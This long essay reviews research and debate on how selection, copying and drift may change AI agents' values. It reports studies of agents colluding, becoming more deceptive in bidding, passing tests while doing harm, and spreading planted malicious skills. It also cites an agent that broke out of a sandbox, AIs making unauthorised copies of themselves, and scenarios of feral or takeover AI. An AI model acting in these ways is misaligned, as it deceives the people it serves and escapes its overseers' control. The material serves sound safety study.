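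If the finding is right, indifference to tradition has itself become a tradition. The climate measure ends in 1900, and many of the people surveyed live far from where their ancestors did, so the indifference has outlasted the climate that produced it. To prosper, the easygoing lineage would likewise need to pass on a tolerance of change more reliably than anything else.

### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson, who described space colonists racing from oasis to oasis, has more recently argued that modern societies have the opposite problem of too little competition. His argument concerns norms that a whole society shares, such as its attitudes to marriage, children, religion and status. Such norms can improve through selection only if many different societies exist and those with harmful norms shrink or disappear.

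Hanson argues that this process has broken down. Trade, travel and mass media have merged thousands of local cultures into a few large ones. Wealth and peace protect societies that would once have fallen to famine or conquest. Technology changes the conditions that norms have to suit, and people revise their norms faster and more deliberately than before. Norms can then drift in harmful directions with nothing to correct them. Hanson's main example is low fertility, which shrinks a culture with each generation. Firms are an exception, since there are still many of them and they still go bankrupt.

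A simple calculation shows how less cultural variety, weaker selection and faster change combine. Suppose the norms best suited to conditions shift by one unit per generation, and selection closes a tenth of the gap between actual and best norms each generation. The gap settles at ten units, where selection closes it as fast as it opens. When selection is weak, the fraction closed is proportional to the variety among cultures multiplied by the strength of selection. Halving both reduces that fraction to a fortieth, and the gap grows to 40 units. If conditions then change twice as fast, it grows to 80.

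Hanson's thesis and the frontier conjecture both link abundance with instability, but for different reasons. In the conjecture, selection favours agents that tolerate some drift, whereas Hanson argues that selection has become too weak to counter it, much as harmful mutations build up at the edge of an expanding population. Societies that kept their old norms wouldn't necessarily do better, because the conditions those norms suited have also changed.

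Critics can dispute the word "harmful". A norm of small families reduces the number of people who hold it, but a couple who wanted two children and had two haven't failed. People endorse some changes in norms, such as the rejection of slavery, and a society that reversed them to increase its population would give up what it values. Hanson's argument still has force as a prediction about which norms will be common later, whether or not people approve of them now.

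Variety also exists within large cultures. Suppose a religious minority makes up 0.1% of a population of constant size, and its numbers would double each generation if all its children stayed. It would then make up half of the population after about nine generations. If 15% of the children leave, this takes about 12 generations, and if half leave, the minority stays at 0.1%. Small groups that combine large families with faithful transmission could therefore end the drift that Hanson describes. Hanson expects something like this, though few people outside those groups would consider it a good outcome.

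People can also choose which norms to adopt, which makes culture unlike either genes or fortunes. They can drop a bad custom without their society collapsing, and may copy what seems to work for their neighbours. Giuliano and Nunn mention English Puritans who founded a colony on Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century and soon turned to slavery and privateering. This change was for the worse, and the settlers made it themselves, without the many generations that selection needs.

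People choose well among customs only when they can see what each custom does. Cooks in much of Latin America traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash before making dough. This prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin, but for most of the custom's history nobody knew that. A cook who asked what the ash was for and got no good answer might reasonably have left it out.

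## Experiments with AI agents under selection

Researchers can restart the same population of AI agents as often as they like, which they can't do with a human culture. They can also read every instruction that one agent passes to the next, and turn selection off to see what still changes without it. The experiments so far are small and short, and nearly all date from 2026.

Papers in this field use "evolve" for several different processes. Some agents may leave more copies than others, the copying process may push every copy in the same direction regardless of which agent is copied, or agents may change their behavior through their own experience. Only the first is selection, and an experiment needs the right comparison to distinguish it from biased copying and individual learning.

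### A market for sums

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, twenty agents each tried to solve the same arithmetic problem every round, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one version, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for errors but paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The researchers ran each version ten times for 25 rounds.

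At first, agents got 37% of the sums right, so the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent lost about 209 units a round. Either loss was enough to bankrupt an agent in about five rounds. A language model then rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt.

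By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, it had fallen to 10%, and the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160. The average agent there was still losing 60 units a round, so about two went bankrupt each round. The market that fined errors replaced fewer than 20 agents per run, but a single rewrite, such as adding an instruction to work step by step, could make a large difference. Late prompts in that market included instructions to double-check calculations, while one in the market that charged for tokens began "You are a silent calculator".

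The underlying language model never changed, and deleting an evolved prompt would have restored the original agent, so selection changed only how the agent behaved under a set of instructions. Some of the prompts put accuracy ahead of speed. An agent can follow such instructions without valuing accuracy, and the experiment could not show whether these agents valued it.

### Copying without selection

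The model that rewrote the prompts might have changed the agents' behaviour even if every agent had been equally successful. Pilgrim and colleagues measured this effect in comparison runs with random removals, which they call neutral. In each round, two rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two others. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and answers grew from 310 tokens to 383.

Neither change was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. But with only ten runs, the tests could easily have missed a real bias, and the researchers do not rule one out. A language model asked to vary a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate, which happens to help with arithmetic.

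In the Price equation, this bias from rewriting would be part of the transmission term. The neutral runs removed agents at random, which makes the selection term zero on average, so they estimate the effect of rewriting alone. Rewriting probably also contributed to the rise of 57 percentage points in the market that fined errors. Subtracting the neutral runs' 29 points would probably overcorrect, because those runs replaced 50 agents each and the market replaced only about 18. If the bias grows in proportion to the number of rewrites, it accounts for roughly 11 of the 57 points.

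In the market that charged for tokens, any such bias would have opposed selection, because agents there became briefer and less accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the final rounds and attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the increase in answer length in the market that fined errors, where answers were not clearly longer than in the neutral runs.

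An earlier experiment, described by Pilgrim and colleagues, lacked this comparison. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language-model agents play a game in which players could give up resources to help one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and gave advice to new agents, who used it to devise their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the models' biases in devising new strategies might explain the changes. Selection could have been identical in all three populations while the new strategies were biased in different directions.

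Copying can also change a population without leaning in any direction. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses what happens when models learn from text that earlier models generated. Suppose a word makes up a share p of the text, and a model generates a new batch of M words. The chance that the batch leaves the word out is

(1 − p)^M.

A word that appears once in every 10,000 words on average is missing from about 37% of batches of 10,000 words. If the new batch replaces all the old text, and the next model can't produce words it has never seen, the loss is permanent. The word's expected frequency stays the same from one batch to the next, so the loss is due to random drift. A rarely expressed value could disappear from a body of text in the same way, even if nobody objected to it.

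Repeated runs can help to separate random drift from biased copying, because drift sends some runs up and others down, whereas biased copying moves the average of all the runs. Riis also shows that selection can preserve what drift would remove. In the paper's model, text loses its longer patterns when people publish whatever the generators produce, but it can keep them if publication rewards correctness or quality. The mathematics applies to simple programs that predict each word from the few before it, and Riis does not claim that modern language models follow it exactly.

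### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market never rewarded wrong answers. When two traits tend to vary together, which biologists call correlation, selection on one also changes the other. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and output length was 0.82. An agent whose answers were one standard deviation shorter than average was typically about 0.82 standard deviations below average in accuracy.

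The correlation was about as strong in the neutral runs as in either market, so selection did not create it. It arises because language models get more long sums right when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens.

Hitchhiking also spreads traits that selection does not favour, but only because they happen to occur in the same lineage as a helpful change. If a lineage lost its fondness for poetry this way, a designer could restore it without undoing the helpful change. The agents in the market could not have restored their accuracy so easily, because the market charged for the steps that made them accurate.

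There was also plenty of opportunity for hitchhiking. In the neutral runs, chance alone reduced the number of founders with surviving descendants from 20 to an average of 6.7. In the market that charged for tokens, the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder. Other peculiarities of that founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity, unless a later rewrite removed them.

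Selection on a correlated trait could change agents' values wherever acting on a value takes effort. Suppose an agent spends 50 tokens checking whether each plan would harm a bystander. A market that charges for tokens favours agents that skip the check, even if everyone in the market would prefer them to make it. Vetting a successor also takes tokens, so charging for computation could unintentionally lower copying fidelity, in a settled market as well as at a frontier.

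### A judge that picks the training data

Another 2026 experiment applied selection to a model's answers. A researcher trained two small language models, with four billion and seven billion parameters, either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge chose two, and the model trained on those. The researcher used separate prompts to measure how far the model's values had changed, based on how often it chose the risky option for gambling and how insecure it made its own coding habits sound for insecure code.

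The researcher borrowed a rule from animal and plant breeding. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S,

where S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the parents a breeder chooses and the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next, and h² is heritability, the fraction of the difference that offspring inherit. Suppose sunflowers average 150 cm, a gardener breeds only from plants that average 180 cm, and the next crop averages 160 cm. Then S is 30, R is 10 and h² is a third. In the Price equation, the selection term would be 30 and the transmission term −20.

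In the experiment, S is the average score of the two answers the judge kept minus the average of all six. The researcher estimated it in advance as

S ≈ spread × agreement.

Spread is the standard deviation of the six scores, and agreement is the correlation between the scores and the judge's preferences. If three of six answers choose the gamble, the average and the spread are both 0.5. A judge whose preferences match the scores exactly keeps two gambling answers, which average 1.0, so S is 0.5. With an agreement of 0.4, S would be about 0.2. Breeders usually also multiply by a number that depends on how small a fraction they keep. For the best two of six, that number is about 0.95 if the scores follow a bell curve, so omitting it makes little difference.

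Across 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in S, the difference that the judge created. Training then passed on most of this difference. A forecast that the model's next score would equal the average score of the answers it had just trained on had an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The first forecast amounts to assuming a heritability of about 1.

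The researcher could also predict a run's final value from measurements in the first round. Applying the rule repeatedly with those measurements held fixed gave an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Most of the change came early. In the gambling example, a steady agreement of 0.4 would raise the share of risky answers from 50% to 70% in one round and to about 88% in the next. That would leave few cautious answers for the judge to reject.

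Some runs were much harder to predict because a judge's agreement depends on which answers it compares, and training keeps changing the answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance events), agreement shifted enough to send some models up the scale and others down. A forecast that kept agreement at its initial level could not have predicted this. Adding random variation to the forecast reproduced the spread of the final values, but did not predict which runs would go up and which would go down.

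The project lasted five weeks and covered only short runs, so its numbers may not hold for larger models or other training methods. It also covered a narrow sample of values, namely gambling and how models describe their own code. A model may describe its habits inaccurately, and training could change the description without changing the code it writes.

Still, the experiment suggests that values can last when a model always gives the same answer, because no judge can change a value by selecting among identical answers. In one run, the answers had become so uniform that the value stayed fixed until the researcher mixed in some of the original model's answers. In another, a value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and a judge that always preferred the least risky answer brought it down. Both were single trials. If models give more varied answers to unfamiliar questions, the same judge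 could change their values faster near a qualitatively new frontier, but the experiment did not vary how familiar the questions were.

### Passing a test

A judge may also select for the wrong thing. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that leave more descendants if they score well on a test. Each model is a collection of what Eicher calls beliefs, but the term covers anything that affects behaviour, so many of them could equally be called values. Each belief has a test score and an actual benefit to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

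In the simplest version, scores and benefits follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them. Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs, which score well on the test but are harmful, is 25% if scores are unrelated to benefit, about 10% if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. With an uninformative test, selection raised this share to 35%, because it removed beliefs that scored badly, whether harmful or not, and half of those that scored well were harmful. Stronger selection mainly made populations settle sooner and barely changed their final state.

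Eicher also started populations with three clusters of beliefs: one beneficial, one nearly neutral, and one harmful but scoring as well as the beneficial one. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of the starting beliefs, 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Comparing these two figures overstates the effect of selection. The deceptive share must have started above 10%, because some beliefs from the other clusters also scored well and did harm.

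Without copying errors, a population could only reshuffle the beliefs it started with. With copying errors and strong selection, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average benefit remained slightly negative.

In the last set of simulations, Eicher tried several remedies. Alone, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the average benefit. Making the test a better guide to benefit reduced deception by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Only a combination of changing questions, a steadily improving test and copying errors reduced deception (by 8.7 points) and increased benefit without lowering test scores. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear whether the combination needed all three.

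Copying values accurately is useful only if the current values are good. Copying errors gave selection more variation to act on, which helped in some tests but not others. But Eicher decided which populations made copying errors and how often, so the simulations do not show which error rate selection would favor. The "models" are lists of numbers, and real values may interact in ways that a list does not capture.

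### Learning within a lifetime

Agents can change a great deal without making copies of themselves. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave language models mathematics problems and let them use a programming tool. The models lost 0.7 units per problem if they used the tool and 0.2 if they reasoned unaided. They earned 5 units for a correct answer to a hard problem and 1.2 for an easy one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

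The agents worked on up to five easy problems before the hard ones, and the results stayed in their prompts. One model, which had been rewarded in training for using the tool, used it on 57% of hard problems after seeing no easy ones and on 17% after seeing five. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59% to 45%. Without that training, the same model's tool use fell from 45% to 25%, but its accuracy fell only from 55% to 50%. The agents had learned to use the tool less, which was sensible on easy problems, but they also did so on hard problems, where the lesson did not hold.

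No agent inherited anything here, and the models' parameters stayed the same. Deleting the record of easy problems would have restored the original behaviour. The new behaviour also looks more like the result of a mistaken belief about when the tool helps than of a change in the agents' goals.

Han and colleagues also studied imitation among eight agents that repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that refused kept what they had, so an agent could expect to gain from colluding if it thought success was more likely than not. Every agent could see the others' choices and how they had turned out.

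When collusion needed four agents, one method of training against it cut the rate from 77% to 36% at first, but the rate rose again over the three rounds. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early failures discouraged collusion, which often almost disappeared.

No agent was copied or went bankrupt, so collusion spread without selection, as a profitable practice can among firms that copy their rivals. The agents' values may not have changed. Some of their written reasoning referred to how many others had colluded in the previous round, which suggests that they had learned what to expect from one another. Their collusion would count as value drift if training had given them a rule against colluding whatever the payoff, but if training had only made them wary of the risk, they had just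 learned that colluding was safer than they had thought.

Training held up much better in a third test, in which two groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Over the six rounds, untrained agents increasingly proposed moves against their own side. Agents trained to keep to their roles consistently kept to them. This result suggests that the rapid erosion of alignment training's benefits, which *Alignment Tipping Process* reports in its abstract, depends on the task and the training.

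*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports another case of individual learning. Agents bid for contracts by describing their abilities to a client who couldn't check the claims. Each agent then reflected on how the bidding had gone and rewrote its own instructions. Afterwards, they won more often and made misleading claims in more of their statements.

In an experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents revised their instructions once, then relied more on deception and got better at it. The study doesn't show that competition created the deception, because most agents had made deceptive claims before any revision. It also can't show, as Ying and colleagues conclude, that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals can't displace once most of a population uses it. Testing that would require a population of honest and dishonest agents competing over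 generations to leave copies. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty could also win often, though their strategies worked less well in new kinds of bidding.

The studies can be sorted by what carried the change and what caused it.

| Study | What carried the change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Selection, perhaps with biased rewriting |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice and new strategies | Selection or biased copying |
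| Judge that picks training data | A model's parameters | Selection among answers |
| Eicher | Lists of simulated beliefs | Selection on test scores, plus random drift |
| Riis | Published text | Random drift or selection |
| Han and colleagues | Record of past results | Individual learning and imitation |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's own instructions | Individual learning |

The small networks in *Alignment by Socialization* also belong with individual learning, because each adjusted its behaviour to the rewards it met.

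### How common drift is

These experiments show that agents' values or behaviour can change under conditions that researchers chose because change seemed likely. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that update their own memories, tools or parameters, and find that none of the work they cite establishes how common drift is when nobody is attacking the agent.

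Much of this research involves an attacker. In one study, researchers planted eight malicious skills, or reusable procedures, in a library from which agents learned to write new ones. Agents imitated the planted skills, and their imitations became examples for later skills. The researchers then removed the original eight. By the fifth round, agents built on one language model were still writing and storing infected skills in 68% of tasks, while those built on two other models returned to normal immediately. A trait can therefore persist after its source is removed if agents copy it from one another, although in this study an attacker had to introduce it.

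Agents can change without an attacker. Chen and colleagues mention experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe. They also describe how an ordinary summary can alter what an agent remembers. Suppose a user asks for short answers on one project, and the agent saves this as a general preference. The request was neither false nor malicious, but the saved version leaves out that it applied to only one project. Similar small misinterpretations could accumulate along a chain of successors.

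Chen and colleagues propose measuring how common such changes are by giving agents only ordinary successes, failures, refusals and corrections. Researchers would keep the agents' permissions and a set of test questions fixed, and check whether the agents became more likely to act without confirmation or share private information. Fixed questions matter because some systems change the standard they use to judge their own updates, and can then report steady improvement while moving further from what their makers originally wanted.

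### Fidelity and frontiers

Copying fidelity could not evolve in any of these studies. In the arithmetic market, every prompt was rewritten using the same instruction to vary it, so no lineage had a more careful way of copying to pass on. In the experiment with a judge, the training procedure stayed the same from round to round. The experiments on learning had no copies whose fidelity could differ.

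None of these experiments compares a frontier with a settled environment. The arithmetic market always had 20 places, so a lineage could grow only as others shrank. Han and colleagues moved agents from easy problems to hard ones, which is a kind of novelty, but solving the hard ones did not give an agent more room to multiply. These experiments therefore neither support nor contradict the conjecture that frontiers favour less faithful copying.

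The arithmetic market could be turned into a test by putting the instructions for rewriting each agent's prompt in the prompt itself. Some instructions would ask for exact copies and others for free variation. Copies would then inherit the method of copying, as organisms inherit modifier genes. Checking a copy before releasing it would have to use up time or currency. Otherwise, the experiment could show whether variation was useful, but not whether rushing out unchecked copies was.

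Researchers could run the market either with 20 places or with new places opening as the population grew, and with either familiar sums or unfamiliar kinds of problem. Running all four combinations would separate the effect of room to expand from the effect of novelty, which the simulation of animals spreading into a warmer region did not do. Each combination would also need neutral runs to check whether the model that does the rewriting tends to drop instructions about copying even without selection.

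The test would need to be much larger than the original. In a population of N agents, chance outweighs advantages smaller than about 1/N, so selection among 20 agents can barely act on a difference of less than 5%. Replacing two agents a round for 25 rounds is also only two and a half generations. A way of copying with a 1% advantage would gain about 2.5% on its rivals in that time, far too little to notice in ten runs.

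## Whether selection will act on the values of AI systems

In the arithmetic market, the researchers chose the rule that determined which agents spread. Outside the laboratory, developers, customers and regulators all influence which AI systems last and what replaces them. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this selection will shape the systems' values and whether AI systems could one day stop it.

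### Do AI systems evolve?

Commercial AI systems already loosely meet Lewontin's three conditions. Models differ, developers build on some and retire others, and a new model usually resembles the last one because the same company trained both in similar ways. The dispute is mainly over which traits this process favours.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among companies and armed forces would produce AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He reasoned that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, and that the same logic could apply to artificial agents.

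In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find this argument unconvincing as it stands. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles the blind process that made animals selfish. They compare AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders select for traits they want, such as docility. Even a ruthless market might then favour obedient machines, because customers want to buy them.

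But domestication doesn't protect values from selection. A breeder who keeps only the friendliest puppies selects for friendliness more strongly than most natural environments would. So the philosophers' reply concerns the direction of selection. If they are right, AI systems will develop the dispositions their human selectors like, and those dispositions will change when the selectors' tastes do.

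In their abstract, which Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reprints, they also concede Hendrycks's point that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if the AIs "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels made a similar distinction in the journal PNAS. They warned about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenarios, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystems, because selfish replication has produced these even in very simple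 digital systems.

Tierra is a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of the parasites. Nobody had programmed the pieces of code to exploit one another. However, they ran in a sealed environment and could not spread to other computers.

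The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions, is harder to classify. Müller and his co-authors see it as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, because humans chose the two sets of programming problems that decide which agents reproduce. Boudry seems to be right about who sets the criterion. But the criterion covers only the ability to write code, so an agent's other dispositions can change freely as long as they don't affect its score.

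The biologists object to the comparison with domestication mainly because AI developers select for cognitive ability, whereas farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that don't help them escape. Selecting for cognitive ability may erode the control that makes breeding possible, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them any harder to control.

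A chess program is a weak test because its abilities apply only to chess. An agent that writes software and manages servers has skills that would help it escape, whether or not it wants to. Boudry's reply is stronger as a claim about what agents want, since skill alone doesn't imply a drive to dominate. Selection for ability would produce that drive only if the two were correlated, as accuracy and length were in the arithmetic market, and the examples of cattle and chess programs can't show whether they are.

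### Many breeders

Müller and his co-authors also object that no single party controls how AI systems reproduce, so they think selection looks more like it does in an ecosystem than in animal breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

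Boudry compares the selection of AI systems to dog breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan and produced many different kinds. When many different people do the selecting, AI systems are less likely to all converge on one selfish type, and even a system bred by criminals serves the criminals' purposes.

Selectors with different preferences can still make AI systems converge on the traits they all reward, including traits they reward unintentionally. Suppose ten groups of users want ten different personalities in an assistant, but all of them stop using an assistant that responds slowly. Personalities will diverge, but every lineage will become faster. Every lineage will also tend to lose any slow safety checks, although no group asked for this.

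### Tests that select for evasion

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that defeat the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This effect depends on inheritance. Suppose 10% of a model's variants deceive their developers, and a test removes 90% of them. Deceivers then make up 1.1% of the survivors. If they passed by luck, a second test cuts their share to about 0.1%. If they passed because of a trait that their successors inherit, the second test removes none of them.

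If deceivers that pass also score 5% better than honest variants in each round, they make up half the population after about 92 more rounds. If each product release is one round, that would take decades at a few releases a year. An automated search might run 92 rounds in a few days, so anyone who counts only product releases can greatly underestimate how much selection has taken place.

Boudry doubts that selection will favour deception in AI systems. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. He also thinks that much apparent deception is storytelling, because a model trained on human writing will produce a rogue machine's lines when someone sets up a story about one. Retraining selects only against deception that people notice, so the outcome depends on how good the tests are and on whether the ability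 to pass them dishonestly is heritable.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary for PNAS, which also published a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), whose paper he had criticised. *Reply to Boudry* argues that breeding can go wrong even while humans stay in charge. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests easily miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing. In 100 million conversations with the public, it would happen about 100 times.

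Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, but argue that it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

Self-copying supplies heredity, but selection also needs copies that differ in ways that affect how many of them survive. A commenter on Boudry's next essay pointed to a recent incident in which an agent system driven by OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents can get past human controls, but it is evidence of selection only if the agents also left altered descendants.

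Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* separates two meanings of "goal": the drives of an evolved animal, which serve its own survival and which it can't set aside, and the narrow targets of a programmed system, which has no interest in lasting beyond them. When a moth's wings fool a bird, the genes for those wings become more common. Boudry argues that no such feedback exists for a deployed language model, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

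That is true of a model whose developer ignores how it performs in use. But if a developer trains the next model on answers that users rated highly, and some of those answers earned their ratings by misleading people, the next model will tend to mislead people too. The feedback that Boudry says is missing would then exist, at least for the tendency to mislead, though it wouldn't follow that the model wanted to survive.

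The two sides now agree about most of the theory. Boudry accepts that developers may understand less and less of how their systems work inside, though he notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and in the earlier essay he thought it plausible that some AI would eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. The biologists accept that controlled breeding differs from blind evolution. The two sides still disagree about how close a feral population is and how bad it would be.

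Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But a parasite needs a living host, whereas the Hungarian centre worries that self-replicating systems would compete with people for resources, and competitors do exterminate one another. Boudry mentions that early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he expects tame AIs to oppose feral ones, whereas the mammoths had no such allies.

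Neither side specifies how an observer could tell that a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. One measure could be the share of running copies that no identifiable person chose to run. Another could be whether the most common variants are still the ones that scored best on their developers' tests.

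### When AI systems design their successors

Breeders usually choose among variants without inventing them, but AI systems increasingly do the inventing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working together had found a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took about 88 hours, then spent another 17 writing the proof in a formal language that a computer can check. In other projects, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents modify agents' code.

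People still supervise much of the design of AI successors through hardware. An AI system can propose any successor, but humans decide which proposals get computers to run on (Harris 2026, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*). There is also no program that can reject a successor with the wrong values the way a proof checker can reject a wrong proof.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways agents can adapt after conditions change, using the model in which a shared environment rewards each copy's action with some probability. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed and better-adapted types slowly become more common. Under Lamarckian evolution, agents also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, agents choose how many variants of themselves to generate, try them, and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, adaptation is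 slowest under Darwinian evolution and fastest under agent-directed evolution.

Darwinian evolution is slow because rare types take many generations to multiply. A type with a 10% advantage needs about 145 generations to rise from one in a million to half the population. Agents that learn or search don't need such a type to exist already. Searching more widely always helps, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants tried, so trying 10,000 variants gives about four times the gain of trying ten.

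The speed is useful only if the agents measure the right thing. For example, the lineage that grew fastest when 80% of its copies chose the task might have an evaluator that wrongly treats 95% as ideal. The lineage starts at 50%, where its size stays constant. As it learns, it passes through 80%, where it grows by 21% a generation, and continues to 95%, where it grows by only 5%. The evaluator records an improvement at every step. Lo and Zhao prove that in such cases more search only brings the agents to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because it acts on real outcomes, but the correction may be slow.

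This result predicts that behaviour will converge on whatever the evaluator rewards, not that values will be faithfully preserved or drift at random. How well the founder's values last therefore depends on whether each generation judges its successors by the founder's standard or by some easier substitute.

### Lineages that improve and lineages that decline

Harris models the same process without assuming that redesign makes anything better. In the model, programs form a tree, and the branches from each program lead to the successors it might design. No program appears twice. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give to its descendants.

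In this model, a program's own fitness matters less than that of its distant descendants. Suppose program A triples once, but its descendants only replace themselves, while program B and all its descendants double every generation. A's lineage leads by three to two after one generation, but after ten it still has three members, while B's has 1,024. Harris measures this long-run growth with a "lineage exponent", which averages fitness across the descendants in each generation and then takes the geometric mean of those averages over time.

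Average fitness can also fall even though selection pushes it up. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term equals the variance of fitness divided by its average, which is never negative. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and the rest 3. The average is 2, the variance is 1, and selection raises the average to 2.5. If successors are on average 30% less fit than the programs that designed them, the new average is 1.75, below the original 2. Harris finds that without further assumptions fitness could fall towards zero.

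Faithful copying prevents this. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness settles at the highest level the tree allows. Good designs then can't vanish just because their successors are worse. This agrees with the reduction principle, though only some of the copies have to be accurate. Like that principle, it doesn't protect values that have no effect on fitness, so two programs with quite different values could both have the highest fitness.

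Selection may produce AI systems that people don't like. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its usefulness and its skill at deceiving whoever judges it, so a program that scores 8 for usefulness and 0 for deception loses to one that scores 6 and 3. Evolution raises both qualities. Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling a judge. This wouldn't help if the task were a poor substitute for what people want, the problem Lo and Zhao describe.

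The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't adapt their designs to what rivals or humans do. It therefore doesn't cover a patient agent that behaves well until humans stop watching.

### The case for decoupling

Everything above assumes that selection keeps acting. The 2022 essay on value stability describes two futures in which it stops. In one, a single AI system improves itself until it dominates the world, with its values intact. In the other, many AI systems design successors that share their values perfectly, so the initial mix of values lasts indefinitely. In a third scenario, competition and random drift keep changing values. The essay puts the probability that competition continues at 30% or more, and criticizes most people who think about AI for assuming one of the other two futures.

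The usual argument for decoupling relies on the patient agent's plan. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a version of this argument. It is roughly that people can gain flexible influence in any way that an agent with bad values and equal resources can. If two agents with different values start with equal resources and grow at the same rate, each agent's values keep their initial share of influence.

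The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any ability could pursue any goal. This is a claim about which minds are possible, but it is commonly misread as implying that minds with different goals are equally likely to arise or last. According to the essay, they might not be, since some goals may be harder to pass on to a successor. Strategy-stealing depends on a stronger claim than the thesis, that goals make no difference to success.

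Digital copying removes one obstacle to making values permanent. In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years. Storing the values is the easier part, because redundant copies make errors rare. If a system keeps three copies of a file, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage to a given part, most of them will be damaged there only about three times in a million. Regular comparison and repair can keep the risk that low indefinitely.

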